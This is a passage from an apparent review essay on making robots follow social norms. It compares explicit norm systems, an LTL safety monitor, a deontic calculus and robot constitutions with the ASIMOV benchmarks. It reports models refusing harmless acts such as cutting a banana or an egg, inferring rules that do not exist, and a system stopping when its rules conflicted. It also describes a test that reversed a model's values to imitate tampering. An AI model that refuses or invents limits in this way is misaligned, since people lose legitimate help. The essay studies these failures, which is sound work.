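They were more skeptical about training a model on human feedback. They asked whether it would take 100 examples, 1,000 or more to capture a request such as "show her some respect". People might also disagree about the answers or have to compare two equally bad options. But a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about respect before anyone rates its answers, so it doesn't have to learn the norm from the ratings alone. Later models have predicted American ratings well, but mostly in ordinary cases, where the letter and the spirit of a norm agree, so their success doesn't settle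 whether they grasp the spirit.

Explicit systems that learn from observation can go wrong in ways that a language model probably wouldn't. Scheutz and Little's program learns from simulated shoppers who follow the store's norms. If it observes only one action in a state, it treats that action as obligatory, and if it observes several, it permits them all. It forbids any action it hasn't observed unless it has instructions or evidence to the contrary. The program then compares the points where the shoppers' paths meet, and can infer that everyone must have a basket at some stage and pay later.

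In an office kitchen, this program might treat white mugs as compulsory because nobody used another color. It would also forbid using the fire extinguisher, because nobody had needed to use it. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an action that looks obligatory may just be the best one available. Language models can also infer too much from what they observe, as Claude Opus 5 did when it inferred no-go zones that did not exist in NormGym, but their general knowledge includes the purpose of a fire extinguisher.

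Nobody in this group thinks observation alone is enough. Malle and colleagues recommended a hybrid in which scientists identify a starting set of legal, moral and social norms for the robot's role, and the robot then learns from instruction, observation and people's reactions. In the Tufts Now interview, Scheutz gave "don't kill, don't steal, be polite" as examples of starting principles. A program with ownership records can check a plan for theft. But "be polite" is as vague as the general reminders in NormAct, which helped only because the models already knew something about politeness. Without that knowledge, a system would need people to spell out what politeness requires in each situation, and language models were attractive because they avoid that work.

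### When the norm itself is wrong

Other critics question the goal that both camps share, which is to make robots follow social norms. As Arnold and Scheutz summarize the criticism, norms can lock in outdated or oppressive practices and marginalize people who lack the power to change them, so a robot that follows current norms may hold back needed change.

Scheutz thinks that "value alignment", the usual name for making machines act in line with human values, should be called "norm alignment", because machines have no values and norms regulate behavior between people. Opening an umbrella over one's head in a meeting, he says, breaks a norm but violates nobody's values. Following a norm can also violate a value. If an office expects its most junior woman to make the coffee, a robot could follow that norm perfectly and still treat her unfairly.

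People may not support the norms they follow. Malle and colleagues note that people can be wrong about how many others comply, and that strong demands sometimes persist after compliance has declined. Suppose all ten people in an office privately dislike the coffee arrangement but think the other nine approve. A survey of what people are supposed to do there will record it as a norm, and a language model may learn it from stories about offices. A robot that relies on either source and brings the coffee order to the junior employee makes the norm look more popular than it is.

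Arnold and Scheutz reply that efforts to change norms can themselves depend on norms, and that robots in social settings can hardly ignore norms altogether. They concede that the criticism deserves a fuller answer. They explain why a robot needs some norms, but not how it should tell the coffee arrangement from one worth keeping.

Olson (2025), in *A Formal Theory of Norms*, argues that artificial agents must be able to learn and reason about both norms and values. In an earlier paper, Olson argues that a robot has to rely on what people tell it about social norms, because these change, but should grasp basic moral norms without such evidence. A system that learns everything from people behaves ethically only if it happens to receive good inputs. Olson therefore proposes giving norm learners moral "guard rails".

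The argument applies to a language model trained on people's writing as much as to a norm list based on a survey. Somebody also has to set the guard rails, and may get them wrong or impose a personal preference on everyone else. An explicit list at least lets the junior employee see the rule and object to it. If the same expectation comes from a model's training, she may have to watch the robot for weeks before she can show that it always brings the order to her.

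## How are explicit norms and language models being combined?

A list of norms lets people read and correct a robot's rules, while a language model lets the robot handle requests in ordinary speech. Robot designers have combined the two in several ways. Stored rules can determine what the robot does while the language model generates what it says. A language model can translate people's rules into logic, which another program then enforces. The rules can also stay in plain English, with the model checking whether each instruction breaks them.

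### Rules decide and the model talks

Dell’Anna and Jamshidnejad (2024), in *SONAR*, controlled a small humanoid robot called Nao with belief-desire-intention reasoning. In this approach, a program keeps separate records of what it takes to be true (beliefs), what it is trying to bring about (desires) and what it has decided to do (intentions). The system works like this:

1. Cameras and microphones detect people, objects and speech.
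2. Every 0.2 seconds, a program collects this information and interprets it with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. A distance of 2 meters might be "low" to a degree of 0.8 and "medium" to a degree of 0.2. A low distance suggests a personal situation, and a medium one suggests a social situation.
3. The reasoner checks which obligations and prohibitions apply. For example, the robot must greet a person who comes within social distance, and it may not bring up any topic before the greeting.
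4. The reasoner chooses a plan. If the plan calls for conversation, a language model writes a reply or a question.
5. Further rules set the manner of speaking, such as a low voice in a personal situation.

The researchers wrote all the rules by hand. There were 16 norms and rules of behavior, plus 13 rules for interpreting situations and adjusting the robot's manner. The language model was DialoGPT, which was trained on Reddit conversations and is long outdated.

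In December 2022, 25 adults at Delft University of Technology talked to two versions of the robot for up to ten minutes each. Both used the same language model, but one spoke the model's replies without applying any norms. Participants greeted the robot, put on a captain's hat, told it a secret, showed interest in an object and said goodbye.

The version with norms greeted 24 of the 25 participants properly and treated all 25 as captains when they wore the hat, calling them "Sir" and saluting. It did worse at interpreting subtler behavior, responding as intended to 18 of the secrets and to only 13 of the participants who showed interest in an object.

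The robot also sometimes followed the right norm at the wrong time. On 11 occasions it became deferential too early, because its rule required only that a captain's hat be visible, and the hat was lying on the table. Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad could trace the mistake to this single condition, and they proposed that the rule require the person to be wearing the hat.

Participants found the version with norms more sociable, considerate and appropriate, and enjoyed talking to it more. It scored significantly higher on 21 of 65 questions, when about three would be expected by chance. But this version also started conversations, followed people's gaze and gestured more, so participants may have liked it as much for being lively as for being polite. The abstract reports higher perceived trust, but the detailed results include no significant difference in trust. Participants were more willing to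 follow this version's advice.

The extra reasoning added only about 0.3 seconds to the average response time, but the robot sometimes paused for much longer. Some participants left the room before the robot said goodbye.

SONAR's rules mostly control when and how the robot speaks. They can make it lower its voice when Priya tells it a secret, but none of them checks whether the language model's next sentence is rude or gives the secret away. Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad also tested a way for the robot to learn from simulated interactions what counts as a "medium" distance in a particular society, but the robot can't learn new rules this way.

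### The model translates and a checker enforces

Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, let people state rules in English and had GPT-4 translate them into linear temporal logic. This is a formal language for statements about order and time, such as "never", "eventually" and "not until". Suppose a visitor to the office kitchen wants coffee, and Tom has given the robot the rule "Don't pick up my mug before I agree." The system would handle it in five steps:

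1. **Translation.** The language model identifies the things the sentence mentions and reduces it to the pattern "don't do A before B". It translates the pattern and puts the details back in:

   > ¬is_grabbed(toms_mug) W has_agreed(tom)

In the formula, ¬ means "not", and W ("weak until") means that the left side must hold until the right side becomes true, if it ever does. Someone who knows the logic confirms that the formula matches Tom's sentence. A monitoring program then turns the formula into a diagram of three states: Tom hasn't agreed yet, Tom has agreed, and the rule is broken. The planner, which is also a language model, proposes walking to the counter and then picking up Tom's mug. The monitor blocks the pickup because it would lead to the "broken" state. A language model generates an explanation that Tom hasn't agreed, and the system adds it to the planner's prompt. The planner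 then proposes picking up the white mug, which the monitor allows.

A language model translates the rule, makes the plan and explains the violation, but it doesn't decide whether the plan breaks the rule.

Yang and colleagues tested the system on 20 simulated household tasks with up to five rules each. The scores below are percentages from the tests that involved handling objects. The model was the June 2023 version of GPT-4, so the scores are out of date.

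| Version | Task completed | No rule broken |
|---|---|---|
| Planner without the rules | 94 | 30 |
| Rules in the planner's prompt | 100 | 56 |
| Rules in the prompt, reworded by experts | 96 | 62 |
| Safety Chip, formulas unchecked | 88 | 94 |
| Safety Chip, formulas checked | 98 | 100 |

In tests on Spot, a four-legged robot, with up to ten rules per task, the Safety Chip again prevented every violation. When the rules were only in its prompt, the planner avoided violations 34% of the time, and it never avoided them when there were more than five rules.

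The perfect scores depend on favorable conditions. The simulator supplied the true locations and states of objects, and in the Spot tests the researchers assumed that the formulas were correct and nothing failed mechanically. The results are good evidence that the monitor enforces a correct formula when given correct facts, but they don't show how often a robot in a real kitchen would have both. The monitor's advantage over putting rules in a prompt is probably smaller now, since leading models in LUDIUS usually followed the house rules they were given.

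The monitor can enforce duties as well as prohibitions. One rule in the tests required anyone who opens the fridge to close it. If the planner tries to finish with the fridge open, the monitor doesn't allow it. This could help with the mop and dish norms in NormAct, though someone would first have to write them as rules.

### How the robot could still get it wrong

A mistranslation can be hard to spot. In standard temporal logic, U ("until") requires its right side to become true eventually, while W does not. If the formula for Tom's mug had U instead of W, the robot could give the visitor the white mug but couldn't finish the task until Tom agreed to lend his. Yang and colleagues' published examples translate "before" with U in one place and W in another, so even careful readers might miss the difference. In the team's tests of movement between rooms, using unchecked formulas reduced the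 share of completed tasks from 98% to 76%.

Even if the formula is correct, the facts may be wrong. If the robot's records list Tom's mug only as a blue mug, the monitor will let the robot pick it up.

The monitor can't enforce a rule that nobody has written. If the white mug is dirty and no rule covers dirty mugs, the monitor will let the robot serve coffee in it. The planner might avoid this using what it learned in training, but NormAct suggests it often won't. Tom's rule also lacks an exception for emergencies, so the monitor would stop the robot from catching his mug as it slid off the counter.

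Finally, two rules may conflict. Suppose the office also requires the robot to give every visitor a clean mug, but Tom's is the only clean one and the water is off. The Safety Chip joins its rules with "and", so no plan can satisfy them all. In three tests where the rules contradicted the task, the system stopped without breaking any rules, while planners with the rules in their prompts carried on and broke some. Stopping is sensible if the alternative is dangerous, but here it would only leave the visitor without coffee. If each norm had a strength, as in Malle and Scheutz's approach, the robot could choose the milder violation.

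### When Tom changes his mind

Some apparent conflicts between norms can be settled by looking at what a person said most recently and how general it was. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2024) formalizes this as rules for inferring a person's current norms from a series of statements, each making an act obligatory, optional or impermissible in some context.

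A prohibition carries over to more specific acts. If Tom says "Don't touch my mug", the robot can infer that it mustn't wash the mug either. An obligation carries over to more general acts, so someone who must wear a helmet must also wear head protection. These inferences are defeasible, so a later statement can block them.

Suppose Tom tells a robot "Don't touch my mug" on Monday and "You may wash my mug" on Wednesday. The later permission creates an exception for washing, but the robot still can't hand the mug to a visitor. If Tom had reversed the order, the general ban would have canceled the earlier permission. A simple policy of following the most specific norm would allow washing in both cases.

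Olson and colleagues argue that the common policy of letting the more specific norm prevail is misleading. They prove that when the more specific norm prevails regardless of order, the norms never conflicted. For example, "You must wash a mug" and "Don't wash mine" are compatible because the robot can wash a different mug.

Following the latest statement isn't always right. Tom may have repeated the general ban because he was annoyed with a colleague, without meaning to withdraw the robot's permission to wash his mug. The calculus also treats every statement as sincere and clear, though people can lie or speak ambiguously, and it requires a list of which acts are special cases of others. A language model could probably supply much of that list, but it could also introduce errors.

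The larger limitation is that the calculus covers only the norms of one person or institution. If Tom forbids lending his mug and Priya tells the robot to lend it, the calculus can't determine whom the robot should obey. Olson and colleagues leave combining different people's norms to future work. Their paper contains proofs but no tests with a robot.

### Rules in plain English

Stating norms in the prompt improved models' choices in SNIC and NormAct. At Google DeepMind, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) put norms in prompts on a much larger scale in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. They call a list of such rules a robot constitution. One constitution includes the rule "I should respect the privacy and property of others," which covers Tom's mug without mentioning it.

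Models wrote most of the rules:

1. The researchers took ordinary images from homes and offices. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a vision-language model from 2024, suggested a dangerous change to each one, such as adding a small child beside the robot. An image generator then made the change.
2. Gemini invented roles for the robot, good and bad instructions, and rules that would prevent the bad ones. An image with a chainsaw on a table produced a rule against pointing a running chainsaw at any living being.
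3. A program went through the rules and added each one to the constitution only if it was new and didn't conflict ethically with the others.
4. A model looked for situations in which a rule gave a bad result, amended the rule and repeated the search. For example, Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human could stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, so the amendment introduced the idea of minimizing harm.

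Sermanet and colleagues recommend that people review and edit a constitution before using it. The robot's model then receives the constitution, an image, context and an instruction, and decides whether the instruction breaks a rule. It also gives a reason, cites the rule and suggests a fix. For example, to refuse to hand over Tom's mug, the model would have to see his name and conclude that lending the mug without asking disrespects his property.

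The researchers measured how often the model's judgments matched people's on ASIMOV, a question set they had built. Guessing would score about 50%. They tested each constitution twice. The second time, they prompted the model to treat good as bad and bad as good but still obey the constitution, to imitate a robot whose model has been tampered with.

| Constitution | Normal (%) | Good and bad reversed (%) | Average (%) |
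|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6 | 33.6 | 58.6 |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1 | 65.1 | 75.1 |
| Two lines about being a good person, amended once | 88.8 | 61.3 | 75.1 |
| 128 generated rules | 85.6 | 63.4 | 74.5 |
| The same 128 rules, amended ten times | 87.7 | 80.9 | 84.3 |

The paper's abstract gives the best average, 84.3%. In normal use, the constitution with that average scored only about 4 percentage points higher than no constitution. This gap may be partly due to a difference in the question, because without a constitution the model had to judge whether an instruction was undesirable, which is vaguer than whether it breaks a rule. The two-line constitution scored slightly higher in normal use than the 128 rules, which helped mainly when the prompt had reversed the model's values.

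The amendments also expanded the 128 rules from about 12,500 characters to 298,000, roughly the length of a short novel. Few people in an office would read that much, so the best-scoring constitution loses much of the benefit of being written in plain English. The test questions mostly concern injuries and other hazards, so the scores are weak evidence about manners.

In a live video test, the system let a user cut a banana but not a hand. In another case, it refused to cut a banana because a rule protected fragile items, and an egg because a rule protected living things. Sermanet and colleagues attribute the banana mistake to a lack of common sense, but regard the egg as a moral question on which people disagree. A rule about respecting property could similarly stop the robot from washing Tom's mug, even if he'd be glad to have it clean.

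Rules can also still conflict. The program is designed to exclude conflicts when it assembles a constitution, but amendments can change what the rules require. Sermanet and colleagues leave detecting and resolving these conflicts to future work. They also propose a protected "safety brain", separate from the model that plans the robot's actions, but didn't build the full system. In a small driving test, a second call to Gemini caught all seven dangerous commands even without a constitution, as long as the prompt included an instruction to reason step by step and a warning about tricks.

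### The later ASIMOV tests

Google DeepMind has since released two more benchmarks under the ASIMOV name. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues introduced ASIMOV-2.0 in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025). *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes it as an upgrade with generated videos and wider coverage of real injuries. The benchmark also tests whether models follow rules about a particular robot's body, such as a limit of 10 kilograms per arm.

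*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* reports that the models it tested, which were current in September 2025, tended to do worse with images, video and actions than with text. Every model broke at least 30% of the constraints when it had to combine the robot's physical limits, the laws of physics and what was visible, according to a summary in *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety* (2026). The models had the rules in their prompts, so much of the difficulty lay in applying them to a scene.

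On July 30, 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced the latest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, alongside its Gemini Robotics 2 models. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* says the benchmark tests whether a model refuses unsafe commands, recognizes impossible tasks and asks a person for help. Asking for help would be a good response when Tom's and Priya's instructions conflict. But *ARC* (2026) points out that the benchmark doesn't address what a specific robot is authorized to do at a specific site. The office would still need its own record of who may lend which mug.

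### What each design keeps

Researchers who worked on explicit norms wanted norms that people could read and correct, each with conditions for when it applies and a strength for settling conflicts with other norms. They also wanted the robot to follow these norms reliably and to explain an action by naming the norm behind it.

| | SONAR | Safety Chip | Robot constitutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the norms | Hand-written rules | English sentences and formulas | English sentences |
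| What decides whether a norm applies | Hand-written conditions | Formulas and facts about the scene | The language model |
| What makes the robot comply | The reasoner's choice of plan | A monitor that blocks actions | The language model's verdict |
| What settles conflicts | A fixed order of priorities | Nothing, so the robot stops | The language model's reading of the rules |
| Source of explanations | The rules that led to the plan | The rule that blocked the action | The rule that the model cites |

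SONAR keeps most of the program. Its reasoner turns obligations into goals, one of the abilities that Malle and colleagues required of a norm-competent robot in 2019. But its norms cover only the situations its designers foresaw. The Safety Chip still enforces rules strictly and can correctly identify the rule that blocked an action, though it needs someone who can read temporal logic. Robot constitutions still list their rules readably, at least while the list is short, but the language model does nearly all the interpreting. A rule that the model cites may not be the real reason for its verdict.

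None of the three designs gives its norms numerical strengths. SONAR's fuzzy degrees measure how well a description fits a situation, so a degree of 0.8 doesn't mean a norm is especially important. The Safety Chip treats every rule as equally binding. Constitutions can rank concerns in words, such as by putting people's safety above the robot's goals, but the model has to judge what that means in each case.

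A developer could use a monitor to enforce the few rules a robot must never break, such as the ban on taking away somebody's wheelchair, and rely on norm strengths or a language model's judgment for milder matters such as dirty mugs. People would still have to agree on which rules are strict, and Tom and Priya may disagree about whether a rule about his mug should be one of them.
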